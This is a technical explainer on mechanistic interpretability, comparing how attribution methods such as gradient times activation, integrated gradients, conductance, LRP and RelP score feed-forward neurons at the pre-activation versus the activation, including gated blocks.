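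For each unit, they took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most and looked for heads with unusually high scores. One head activates the unit for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Two other heads activate a unit for "number", one in rankings such as "number one" and the other for things like passport numbers. A unit's activation alone wouldn't separate these uses, because it is high in all of them.

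Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head is active and then tested the descriptions on new prompts. In GPT-2 Large the average score was 0.575, where guessing would give about 0.5, so the clear examples aren't typical. They also zeroed individual heads. As expected, the probability of the predicted word fell more on prompts where the head was active, but the drops were small. Neo and colleagues suggest that similar heads may be active in the same contexts, or that later heads may compensate. The dot product exactly measures a head's direct contribution to the unit, but it may not reliably predict how the output changes when that head is removed.

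### How many upstream units matter

An exact sum with tens of thousands of terms isn't much of an explanation. Knittel and Pfister therefore tested how many of the terms a hidden unit needs. They scored each upstream component by how much its contribution varies between inputs:

$$R_{s\to i} = (k_i\cdot u_s)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_s/N).$$

A component scores highly for a hidden unit if its vector lines up with the unit's input weights and its activation varies a lot. For each hidden unit, the test kept the actual values of the highest-scoring components and the embeddings, replaced every other activation with its average, and compared the resulting pre-activation with the real one. The test covered all hidden units in four GPT-2 models and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with gated blocks, where the gate value was tested.

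With 5% of the upstream components, the patched pre-activations in most layers still distinguished active from inactive cases with an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active case ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. Random selection did much worse, reaching only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers with 25% of components. In the first layer, 1% of components is nearly enough because the token and position embeddings dominate the pre-activations.

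These small percentages still cover many components. A hidden unit in the seventh layer of the smallest GPT-2 model has about 23,800 upstream components, going by the model's dimensions, so 5% is about 1,200. In the 25th layer of GPT-2 XL, 5% is about 9,700. Fewer of them matter on any single input, because most are inactive. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if 5% of upstream units are active, keeping 10% of the components leaves about 0.5% with a meaningful effect. That would be around 120 components in the smaller model. To check this, they set all but the most active 5% or 15% of upstream units to an average inactive value, and the results barely changed.

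In a further test they applied every unit's mask at the same time, so that errors could build up from layer to layer. Masking a random 25% of the connections made the model's predictions noticeably worse, while masking the lowest-scoring 25% made almost no difference. As they kept fewer components, their method eventually lost its advantage over keeping the components with the most variable activations. This happened when they kept between 5% and 10% of components in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones and between 15% and 25% in Qwen. Within GPT-2, the method therefore had to keep a larger share of the components in the larger models, which also have more components in total. That isn't encouraging for models well beyond the 1.5 billion parameters of the biggest one tested. The experiments also show only that the selected components are sufficient, not that the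 model needs them.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained dictionaries that rewrite a model's internal vector as a few active features. A LessWrong post, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, reports that each SAE feature is usually slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Knittel and Pfister, who studied hidden units rather than learned features, replaced the tail with its average, and accepted some loss of accuracy.

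### Adding up whole blocks

The case for the block output $m$ starts at the end of the model, where the logit of a token $t$ is the dot product of a fixed vector $v_t$ with the normalised residual stream. If the final normalisation is fixed at $N$, the logit is a sum over components, and layer $i$'s feed-forward block contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\,v_t\cdot m^{(i)}.$$

This is called direct logit attribution. For "The parents", replacing $v_t$ with $v_{\text{are}} - v_{\text{is}}$ gives each block's contribution to the difference between the two logits. One block might add 1.1, an attention head might add 0.8, and another block might subtract 0.3.

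All of these numbers are in logits, and an attention head writes a vector with the same coordinates as $m$, so we can compare a feed-forward block with an attention head directly. This would be awkward at $h$ because an attention head has no counterpart to a block's hidden units.

The rotation argument doesn't affect this use of $m$. If we rotate the residual stream, both $v_t$ and $m$ rotate, and their dot product stays the same. The individual terms of the dot product change, but the score for the whole block depends only on their sum.

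The total also divides exactly among the hidden units, with unit $j$ contributing $h_j\,(v_t\cdot w_j)/N$. For direct effects on the logits, readings at $m$ and $h$ are therefore consistent but differ in their level of detail. Neo and colleagues used a similar dot product, between each unit's output weights and every token's embedding, to choose their word-predicting units.

Direct logit attribution misses any effect a block has through later layers, so it suits late layers better than early ones. The query neurons of Yu and Ananiadou, for example, could contribute almost nothing directly and still matter a great deal. A score for a whole block is also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues object that large components play many unrelated roles, so they look for smaller units.

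### Why dictionaries and circuits use the block output

According to Dunefsky and colleagues, researchers typically train SAEs for feed-forward blocks on the block output. Their transcoders also have $m$ as the training target, although they read the block's input. The loss is

$$\lVert m - \hat m\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|,$$

where $\hat m$ is the transcoder's output, $a_i$ are the activations of its features and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues aim at the same vector.

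The rest of the model receives only $m$ from the block, so a substitute that reproduces $m$ accurately can replace the block. Features that write in residual stream coordinates can also connect to later features and to the logits through simple dot products. The smaller width of $m$ was probably another reason to choose it, since it reduces the storage needed for activations and the compute needed to train dictionaries.

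The arbitrary coordinates of $m$ do little harm to a dictionary, because it learns its own directions and could learn the rotated directions equally well if we rotated $m$. This argument applies only to learned features. It does not apply to the neuron baseline that Marks and colleagues compared with learned features in their work on feature circuits, because that baseline used the coordinates of the block output.

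Reading only at the output also makes it hard to see how a feature arises. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE feature after a block responds to an earlier feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt can reveal this connection, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect. The gradient between the two features changes with the input because it passes through every nonlinearity in the block. A transcoder avoids this by learning features that read before the block and write after it, so the connections between features in different layers are fixed dot products.

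### Scoring single weights

Linear projections offer one more thing to score: the entries of their weight matrices. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, do this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with a score at the model's output and passes it backwards, dividing it at each linear layer in proportion to the contributions. If output $j$ of a layer has value $z_j$ and relevance $R_j$, the weight $W_{ji}$ that connects it to input $a_i$ receives

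$$R_{ji} = \frac{a_i W_{ji}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

If $z_j = 3$ is the sum of two contributions, 2 and 1, and has relevance 0.6, the two weights receive 0.4 and 0.2. This split again relies on $z_j$ being the exact sum of the contributions, and it needs a small correction when $z_j$ is close to zero. Hatefi and colleagues average the scores over a set of reference texts and prune the lowest-scoring weights.

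They first used this to compress models by removing half of the weights in every row of the linear layers, without retraining. The table gives the perplexity afterwards, where lower is better. Wanda, an existing method, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input and needs no backward pass.

| Score used for pruning | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned model) | 7.98 | 5.48 | 6.13 |
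| Size of weight | 24.42 | 16.13 | 206.82 |
| Wanda | 11.52 | 6.94 | 9.86 |
| LRP | 11.85 | 7.14 | 9.82 |

LRP has no clear advantage here, and Wanda's pruned models were slightly more accurate on a set of standard tasks. With 8,192 reference texts instead of 128, LRP reached 11.35 on TinyLlama. Tracing relevance back from the output doesn't seem to help much with general compression.

LRP helped more with specific behaviours. Hatefi and colleagues tested a 125-million-parameter OPT model on working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. Under each method's best settings, LRP found smaller circuits of weights than Wanda or plain gradients. Circuits of individual weights could also be sparser than circuits of whole neurons and attention heads. This is plausible, since a neuron that matters to a task may still have many connections that don't.

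They then looked for components that were relevant to toxic responses but not to ordinary text. Removing 100 units from the first projections of the feed-forward blocks, about 0.3% of the total, made responses to 93 toxicity-triggering prompts less toxic on average, without reducing general performance. Removing about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, similarly reduced repetitive text.

An activation score describes what a unit did at one token of one prompt, whereas a weight score, averaged over many texts, indicates which permanent connections a kind of behaviour relies on. This makes weight scores useful for compressing or editing the model. They still depend on the reference texts, and Hatefi and colleagues warn that poorly chosen ones could mix the target behaviour with general abilities. Pruning tests like theirs are also uncommon. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues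 (2026) say that researchers increasingly use attribution to select neuron rows in weight matrices, but rarely test directly whether those rows are causally important.

### What linearity leaves open

For any direction $d$ in the residual stream, the dot product $d\cdot x$ splits exactly among earlier components, just as $k_i\cdot x$ does, even if $d$ is random and the model doesn't use it. The directions $k_i$ are special because the block applies a nonlinearity to each $k_i\cdot x$ separately. The case for $z$ therefore relies on the nonlinearity to determine which directions count as units, and linearity only provides a good way to explain their inputs.

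Weight scores have this problem on the residual-stream side. An entry of $W_{\text{in}}$ connects a hidden unit to one coordinate of the residual stream, and rotating the residual stream would change that entry without changing what the model computes. This matters for interpreting a single weight as a meaningful connection, but not for compression, where the aim is to remove stored numbers. The dot products that Knittel and Pfister use avoid the problem because they connect one hidden unit to another without depending on the residual stream's coordinates.

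At $m$, the scores of individual coordinates also add up exactly, but the coordinates are arbitrary. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from hidden activations.

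## How scores change across the nonlinearity

Computing a hidden unit's attribution score at its pre-activation $z$ instead of its activation $h = \varphi(z)$ can change the score. Patching gives the same result at both points, but gradient times activation can give scores with opposite signs.

The method definitions below come from the papers named with them. The comparisons between $z$ and $h$ follow from those definitions by ordinary calculus, and only one, a rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, appears in the papers themselves. The comparisons apply to the plain block, where each unit has a single pre-activation. Gated blocks need an extra rule.

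Write $G = \partial y/\partial h$ for the gradient of the metric $y$ with respect to a unit's hidden activation. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pre-activation is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z} = \varphi'(z)\,G,$$

where $\varphi'(z)$ is the slope of the nonlinearity at $z$.

### Gradient times activation

With a zero baseline, the unit's score is $\varphi(z)\,G$ at $h$ and $z\,\varphi'(z)\,G$ at $z$. The ratio of the second to the first is

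$$\frac{z\,\varphi'(z)}{\varphi(z)}.$$

$G$ cancels, so the ratio depends only on the unit's own pre-activation and not on the rest of the model.

For an active ReLU unit, $\varphi(z) = z$ and the slope is 1, so the ratio is 1. An inactive ReLU unit scores 0 at both points. Neurons in a ReLU model therefore rank the same at $z$ and $h$.

For SiLU, $\varphi(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, and its slope is $\sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. The ratio simplifies to

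$$1 + z\,(1 - \sigma(z)).$$

At $z = 2$ this is 1.24, so the unit's score is 24% larger at $z$ than at $h$. At $z = -2$ it is −0.76, so the two scores have opposite signs. GELU behaves similarly. The table gives both scores with $G = 1$.

| $z$ | SiLU, score at $h$ | SiLU, score at $z$ | GELU, score at $h$ | GELU, score at $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
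| −1 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.16 | 0.08 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

The signs differ because SiLU is not monotonic. As $z$ falls from 0, SiLU falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near $z = -1.28$, then rises back towards 0. Its slope is therefore negative for $z$ below −1.28, and at $z = -2$ it is −0.09. Gradient times activation multiplies this slope by −2, as if the curve were a straight line from 0 to −2, and gets +0.18. The unit's activation actually changes from 0 to −0.24.

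The score at $h$ has the right sign here. If the later layers were linear, the unit's contribution relative to zero would be exactly −0.24 times $G$. The error in a gradient score at $h$ comes only from curvature in the later layers, while a score at $z$ also has error from the unit's own nonlinearity.

GELU has its minimum near $z = -0.75$, so the signs start to differ closer to zero. Pre-activations below this point are not rare. The GELU unit for speech verbs described earlier has an average pre-activation of −2.0, where the ratio is about −3.7.

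A contrasting input as the baseline causes disagreement even for ReLU. If the unit has pre-activation $z_0$ and activation $h_0 = \varphi(z_0)$ on the contrasting input, the two scores are

$$(h - h_0)\,G \quad\text{at } h, \qquad (z - z_0)\,\varphi'(z)\,G \quad\text{at } z.$$

A ReLU unit that goes from $z_0 = -3$ to $z = 1$ scores $G$ at $h$ and $4G$ at $z$. Three quarters of the change in $z$ happened while the unit was inactive and had no effect on the output.

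The problem is worse for a unit that switches off. The unit in the earlier subject-verb example had activation 1.0 on "The parent", activation 0 on "The parents" and a gradient of −0.4, which gave it a score of 0.4. Suppose it is a ReLU unit with a pre-activation of −0.5 on "The parents". Its score at $z$ is $(-0.5 - 1.0) \times 0 \times (-0.4) = 0$, because an inactive ReLU has zero slope. A researcher who read at $z$ would miss this unit, even though the reason to use a contrasting pair is to find units that respond to only one of the two prompts.

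Gradient times difference is also called attribution patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* presents it as a fast approximation to activation patching that covers every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the original value from the patched one, which reverses the signs used here but doesn't affect whether the readings at $z$ and $h$ agree.

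### Overwriting a unit

Patching a unit at $z$ replaces $z$ with $z_0$, and the model then computes $\varphi(z_0) = h_0$. Patching it at $h$ writes $h_0$ directly. The rest of the model receives $h_0$ either way, so the effect on the output is the same. This holds for any nonlinearity. It also holds when several units or a whole layer are patched, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately.

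Zero ablation also gives the same score on either side of the nonlinearity, because ReLU, GELU and SiLU all map 0 to 0. But a logistic unit maps 0 to 0.5, so setting its pre-activation to zero would leave it half active.

Mean ablation gives different results at $z$ and $h$. Suppose a ReLU unit has pre-activation 2 on one input and −2 on another. Its average pre-activation is 0, so ablation at $z$ gives it an activation of $\varphi(0) = 0$. Its activations are 2 and 0, so ablation at $h$ gives it their average, 1. In general, a ReLU unit's average activation is never below the activation at its average pre-activation, and it is higher whenever the unit has positive pre-activations on some inputs and negative ones on others.

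Mean-ablating a rarely active unit at $z$ can give a different activation from mean-ablating it at $h$. Suppose a ReLU unit has pre-activation 3 on one token in twenty and −1 on the rest. Its average pre-activation is −0.8, so ablation at $z$ sets its activation to 0, as zero ablation would. Ablation at $h$ sets it to 0.15. The difference is small for one unit, but testing a circuit means ablating nearly every unit, and thousands of small shifts could add up. A circuit that passes Arora and colleagues' test, which averages $h$, might therefore fail one that averages $z$.

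A practical advantage of averaging at $h$ rather than $z$ is that setting every hidden unit to its average activation produces exactly the block's average output, because the output projection is linear. A researcher who wants a test that doesn't depend on the reading point could instead patch in values from many randomly chosen inputs, one at a time, and average the resulting metrics. Patching in values from a single input gives the same result at $z$ and $h$, so the average is also the same.

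The effect of scaling a unit also depends on whether the scaling is applied to the pre-activation $z$ or the activation $h$. Arora and colleagues steer groups of hidden units by multiplying their activations by a number between −4 and 4. For a ReLU unit at $z = 2$, doubling either $z$ or $h$ gives an output of 4. Multiplying $h$ by −1 gives −2, a value ReLU can never produce, while multiplying $z$ by −1 makes the unit output 0. For a SiLU unit at $z = -2$, doubling $h$ changes it from −0.24 to −0.48, while doubling $z$ changes $h$ to −0.07.

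### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients (IG), the method behind the knowledge-neuron scores, in 2017 to attribute a model's output to its inputs. As Arora and colleagues restate it, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $x'$ is the baseline input. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness.

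The original method covers only inputs. Researchers have since extended it to internal units in several ways, and changing where scores are read affects these extensions differently.

The simplest extension, which Dai and colleagues used, moves one unit along its own path. Let $Y(h)$ be the metric when the unit has activation $h$. The score at $h$ is then the effect of patching the unit, $Y(h) - Y(h_0)$. At $z$ it is

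$$\int_{z_0}^{z} Y'(\varphi(t))\,\varphi'(t)\,dt = Y(\varphi(z)) - Y(\varphi(z_0)),$$

which is the same number. The method therefore spends 10 or 20 gradient calculations on approximating a number that a single patched run gives exactly, so it saves time only when many units can share a path.

IG picks up units that switch off, because they are active along part of its path. For the unit that goes from $z_0 = 1$ to $z = -0.5$, the slope is 1 along two thirds of the path and 0 along the rest. With a constant $G$ of −0.4, the score at $z$ is $-1.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (-0.4) = 0.4$, the same as at $h$.

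Software approximates the integral by summing over a few steps, so the scores at $z$ and $h$ can differ slightly. Suppose a ReLU unit moves from $z_0 = -1$ to $z = 0.5$, and the metric is its activation $h$. The true score is 0.5. At $h$, the gradient is 1 at every step, so the result is exact. At $z$, the unit is active at four of ten equally spaced steps, so the result is $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$.

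#### Moving a whole layer at once

Most researchers who apply IG to internal units need to score many units with little compute. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used IG because attribution patching underestimated the effects of nodes in the first feed-forward block and the early residual stream. They calculated gradients at 10 points between a node's values on two inputs and multiplied the result by the difference between those values.

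Each step seems to move all the units in a layer together, although the formula Marks and colleagues give doesn't settle this on its own. They say they can score any number of nodes in parallel as long as none depends on another, and that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the network. The number of units in a layer doesn't affect it.

Arora and colleagues call this version IG-activations and build on the same code. Their formula overwrites a single unit, but they report using only 10 backward passes. That is far too few to move hundreds of thousands of units one at a time, so they presumably moved the units together as well.

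When many units change together, the scores can depend on whether they are read at $z$ or $h$, because a straight path in $z$ is generally curved in $h$. For example, with two ReLU units and the metric $y = h_1 h_2$, the output responds only when both units are active. The baseline input gives $z = (-1, 0)$ and the actual input gives $z = (1, 1)$, so the activations go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ and $y$ goes from 0 to 1.

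On a straight path in $h$, both activations equal $\alpha$. The gradient for each unit is the other unit's activation, which averages 0.5 over the path, so each unit scores 0.5.

On a straight path in $z$, the first unit has pre-activation $-1 + 2\alpha$ and stays inactive for the first half. By the time it becomes active, the second unit is already at 0.5. The scores are

$$2\int_{1/2}^{1} \alpha\,d\alpha = 0.75, \qquad \int_{1/2}^{1} (2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0.25.$$

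The first unit now gets three times the credit of the second. The total is 1 in both cases, because both paths have the same endpoints and the scores add up to the change in the metric.

Neither division is wrong. The output requires both units, and the credit for their interaction is divided differently along each path. According to the post *Interpretability*, the most widely agreed-upon axioms for attribution narrow the choice to a class of methods called path attributions, but not to a single method. Changing the reading point replaces one path with another, and those axioms don't favor either.

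The choice of path makes no difference if the later layers are linear in $h$, since there are no interactions between neurons to divide. It also makes no difference for ReLU with a zero baseline, because the path is straight both before and after the nonlinearity. An active unit's pre-activation and activation both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and an inactive unit's activation stays at zero. GELU and SiLU bend the path even with a zero baseline.

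### Conductance and IG-inputs

Conductance avoids choosing a path inside the model. It moves the model's inputs from $x'$ to $x$, as the original IG does, and lets the hidden units follow. A unit's score counts only the part of the output's change that passes through it. Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the method, and Shrikumar and colleagues found a cheaper way to compute it. For a unit with value $v$, the score is

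$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\,\frac{dv}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, software multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in $v$ since the previous step, and adds up the results.

The exact score is the same at $z$ and $h$. With $F$ as the metric, the integrand is $G\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}$ at $h$ and $\varphi'(z)\,G\,\frac{dz}{d\alpha}$ at $z$. The chain rule gives $\frac{dh}{d\alpha} = \varphi'(z)\frac{dz}{d\alpha}$, so the two integrands are equal at every point on the path. When the integral is approximated with a finite number of steps, the two scores match only approximately.

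According to Arora and colleagues, recent benchmarks of gradient-based attribution don't use conductance. Hanna and colleagues introduced a close relative in 2024, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs. It also moves the model's inputs, but it first averages the gradient over the path and then multiplies by the unit's total change:

$$(v - v_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial v}\,d\alpha.$$

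Arora and colleagues call the path integral misspecified because it ignores how much the unit moves at each step. They consider it a reasonable approximation to conductance if the unit moves at a fairly constant rate.

That condition rarely holds at both reading points. If $z$ changes at a constant rate, $h$ does too only where the nonlinearity is linear. In the example of two ReLU units, suppose both pre-activations change at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. IG-inputs then matches conductance at $z$. At $h$, it gives the first unit $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, because it includes the gradient from the first half of the path, when that unit wasn't changing. The two scores at $h$ add up to only 0.75.

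| Method | Unit 1 at $z$ | Unit 1 at $h$ | Unit 2 at $z$ | Unit 2 at $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, or IG with one unit moved | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IG with both units moved | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| IG-inputs | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Patching gives both units a score of 1 because resetting either one removes the whole output. Conductance divides a total of 1 between them. The two methods measure different things, but neither method's scores depend on whether the researcher reads at $z$ or $h$.

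The match between IG-inputs and conductance at $z$ relies on the pre-activations moving steadily with the input, so it is not a reason to prefer $z$ in general. In later layers, each pre-activation depends on many earlier nonlinearities, so IG-inputs can differ from conductance both before and after the feed-forward nonlinearity.

### Relevance propagation

The proportional split that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses applies only to linear layers, so the nonlinearity needs its own rule.

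Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use the identity rule. The nonlinearity has one input and one output for each unit, so the input receives all of the output's relevance:

$$R_z = R_h.$$

A unit's score is therefore the same at both reading points by definition. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) notes that most LRP methods treat activation functions this way, even smooth ones, and that this works in practice for GELU.

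The identity rule produces this agreement by convention, whereas the agreement under patching follows from what the model computes. The rule does suit functions that map 0 to 0, such as ReLU, GELU and SiLU. Achtibat and colleagues treat softmax differently partly because its output isn't zero when its input is, and the same reasoning would count against using the identity rule for a logistic unit.

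The identity rule is easy to implement by freezing part of the nonlinearity. SiLU is $z$ times $\sigma(z)$, and GELU is $z$ times the normal cumulative probability of $z$. If we treat the second factor as a constant $c$ during the backward pass, the unit becomes linear:

$$h = c\,z, \qquad c = \frac{\varphi(z)}{z}.$$

For SiLU at $z = -2$, the multiplier $c$ is 0.12, while the true slope is −0.09. Because $c$ is never negative for ReLU, GELU or SiLU, freezing it removes the sign flip caused by a negative slope. Freezing $c$ also affects the scores of units in earlier layers, because those scores pass back through it. For ReLU, $c$ equals the slope, so freezing it changes nothing.

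RelP, short for relevance patching, combines this backward pass with the difference used in attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient with a propagation coefficient $\rho$, the multiplier that LRP assigns to a unit. Arora and colleagues get it by taking the gradient of a replacement model, in which they freeze the nonlinearities, the attention weights and the normalisation at their values on the current input. The forward pass doesn't change. With the sign convention used here, the score is

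$$(v - v_0)\,\rho_v.$$

This requires one backward pass, compared with the 10 that Arora and colleagues used for IG.

Let $\rho$ be the coefficient at $h$. The coefficient at $z$ is then $c\rho$, because the frozen nonlinearity multiplies by $c$. With a zero baseline, the score at $z$ is

$$z \cdot c\rho = h\rho,$$

which is the score at $h$. This agrees with LRP's identity rule.

With a contrasting input as the baseline, the two scores are

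$$(h - h_0)\,\rho \quad\text{at } h, \qquad (z - z_0)\,c\rho = (h - c z_0)\,\rho \quad\text{at } z.$$

The two scores agree only if $h_0 = c z_0$ or $\rho = 0$. The backward pass uses the current input's multiplier, $c$, for both inputs, so the first condition fails when the unit's multiplier on the contrasting input, $c_0 = h_0/z_0$, is different.

For a SiLU unit with $z = 2$ and $z_0 = -2$, the multiplier is 0.88 on the current input and 0.12 on the contrasting one. The score is $2.0\rho$ at $h$ and about $3.5\rho$ at $z$. A ReLU unit has multiplier 1 when active and 0 when inactive, so its scores at $h$ and $z$ agree if it stays in the same state and can differ if it switches. RelP at $z$ therefore misses the unit that switches off between "The parent" and "The parents", as gradient times difference does.

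A result about RelP at $h$ doesn't necessarily apply at $z$. Arora and colleagues used RelP both with paired inputs and with a zero baseline, and read the scores at the hidden activations. In a plain block, choosing $z$ instead of $h$ would change only the paired scores.

LRP's treatment of other operations is more controversial. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) proves that AttnLRP's rules for products of two variables violate implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. These rules matter in attention, so the violation could affect how much relevance reaches the unit. The objection doesn't apply to the identity rule, so it doesn't affect the equality between $z$ and $h$.

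### Where AttnLRP reads neurons

AttnLRP extends LRP to attention, and its backward pass also produces scores for internal units. For feed-forward neurons, Achtibat and colleagues read the output of the last nonlinearity in the block, $\text{GELU}(W_1 x)$, which is the hidden activation, although they write it as $z$. They choose these neurons, which they say encode factual knowledge, partly for that reason and partly because each neuron writes its value vector, a row of the second weight matrix, to the residual stream, as in the key-value view.

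The method was tested on Phi-1.5, a language model with plain feed-forward blocks. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which the model continues with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons was number 3948 in layer 17. The texts that activate it most are about cold temperatures, and its row promotes words for cold places, winter sports and animals from cold regions. For "Children love to eat sugar and", the most relevant neuron promotes words about sweets. Turning off the first neuron and strongly amplifying the second made the model write that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

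These few striking examples don't show how often the highest-ranked neurons have such clear roles. Achtibat and colleagues' main quantitative tests evaluate the relevance scores of input tokens. They compared how quickly the prediction changed when they removed the most relevant tokens first with how quickly it changed when they removed the least relevant first. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93, IG 4.05 and gradient times input 0.18. This is good evidence that the modified backward pass is less noisy than a plain gradient, but it isn't a direct test of the scores of hidden units.

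With the identity rule, Achtibat and colleagues would have got the same ranking at the pre-activation as at $h$. Their choice of $h$ matters for later steps, such as amplifying a neuron, because the effect of scaling depends on whether it is applied to $h$ or to the pre-activation.

Users of the LXT software library choose which tensor to read. Its *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* explains that relevance at any layer is the activation times the modified gradient. The example in *Latent Feature Attribution* reads the output of each complete layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which is the residual stream, and sums the coordinates to get one score per token. The example doesn't name a tensor for feed-forward neurons or say why one reading point would be better than another.

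LXT also has a slower implementation. In its version of *Latent Feature Attribution*, the backward hooks return LRP scores instead of gradients. A user who multiplied these scores by the activation, as the faster implementation requires for gradients, would count the activation twice.

The equality between $z$ and $h$ is also a simple way to check the faster version. In a GELU model, the activation times its modified gradient should be the same before and after the nonlinearity. If the two values differ by more than rounding error, the nonlinearity is probably still using its ordinary gradient.

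### Which methods agree

The table applies to exact integrals and a plain block. "Switches" means a ReLU unit goes from active to inactive or the reverse. Scores listed as different may still be equal for particular inputs.

| Method | ReLU: scores at $z$ and $h$ | GELU or SiLU: scores at $z$ and $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Patching with values from another input | agree | agree |
| Zero ablation | agree | agree |
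| IG, one unit moved alone | agree | agree |
| Conductance | agree | agree |
| LRP with the identity rule | agree | agree |
| RelP, zero baseline | agree | agree |
| Gradient times activation, zero baseline | agree | differ, with opposite signs below about −0.75 (GELU) or −1.28 (SiLU) |
| IG, whole layer moved together, zero baseline | agree | differ |
| Gradient times difference, contrasting input | differ if the unit switches | differ |
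| RelP, contrasting input | differ if the unit switches | differ |
| IG, whole layer moved together, contrasting input | differ if any unit in the layer switches | differ |
| IG-inputs | differ if the unit switches along the path | differ |
| Mean ablation | differ if the unit is active on only some inputs | differ |

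## Gated blocks, where a unit has two linear inputs

Arora and colleagues point out that most modern language models use gated blocks, where a hidden unit has two linear inputs, the gate value $g$ and the up value $u$, instead of one pre-activation. The unit's activation is $h = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, so a researcher can read the unit's attribution score at $g$, $\text{SiLU}(g)$, $u$ or $h$.

We can compare the options on a single unit with $g = 2$ and $u = -3$. $\text{SiLU}(2)$ is 1.76, so $h$ is −5.28. Suppose the gradient of the metric with respect to $h$ is 1 for every value of $h$. The unit's contribution relative to zero is then exactly −5.28, and if a method gives a different score, the difference comes from the gating, not from the later layers.

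### Gradient times activation

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $u$ is $\text{SiLU}(g) = 1.76$, and the gradient with respect to $g$ is $\text{SiLU}'(g)\,u = 1.09 \times (-3) = -3.27$. Gradient times activation therefore gives

$$-3 \times 1.76 = -5.28 \quad\text{at } u, \qquad 2 \times (-3.27) = -6.54 \quad\text{at } g.$$

The score at $u$ equals the score at $h$ for every unit, because $h$ is proportional to $u$ when $g$ is fixed. The score at $\text{SiLU}(g)$ is also −5.28, because $h$ is proportional to $\text{SiLU}(g)$ when $u$ is fixed. With a zero baseline, a researcher could therefore mix up $\text{SiLU}(g)$, $u$ and $h$ and still get the right scores. The same mistake can change a ranking by activation size, because a unit with a large $\text{SiLU}(g)$ and a $u$ near zero adds almost nothing to the block's output.

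When $g = 2$, the score at $g$ is 24% too large, just as the score at $z$ is in a plain SiLU block with $z = 2$. The score has the wrong sign when $g$ is below about −1.28. At about −1.28 it is 0 regardless of the unit's output, even when $u = -6$ and the unit's activation is 1.67.

Adding the gate and up scores gives −11.83, more than twice the unit's real contribution, because each input's score already includes the whole product. A researcher who records the outputs of both projections and sums their scores for each unit therefore counts the product twice.

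### The half rule

RelP corrects the gate's score by freezing part of the nonlinearity, but the double counting remains. Arora and colleagues treat $\sigma(g)$ as a constant $c$, so the unit becomes

$$h = c\,g\,u.$$

The gradient with respect to $g$ is $cu$, and the gradient with respect to $u$ is $cg$. Multiplying each by its input gives

$$g \cdot cu = h, \qquad u \cdot cg = h.$$

Each input now scores −5.28, and the total is $2h$, or −10.57.

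They also reach the factor of two through a theorem of Euler's. If the block's normalised input $x$ doubles, then $g$ and $u$ both double, and with $c$ frozen $h$ becomes four times as large. In general $h(\alpha x) = \alpha^2 h(x)$, which makes $h$ a homogeneous function of degree 2. Euler's theorem says that for a homogeneous function $f$ of degree $k$,

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x).$$

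With $k = 2$, input times gradient always adds up to $2h$. RelP makes attention and normalisation linear, so for them $k = 1$ and the scores already have the right total.

The half rule corrects this by dividing the gradient by two whenever it passes backwards through the product of the two branches. In the example, the gate and the up value now receive −2.64 each, which add up to the score of −5.28 at $h$.

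Without the half rule, the weight of a path from an early unit to the output doubles at every gated block it passes through, so a path through ten later blocks would be overweighted by a factor of 1,024. Comparisons between units in the same layer would still be fair if the units affect the output only directly, but comparisons between layers would be badly distorted.

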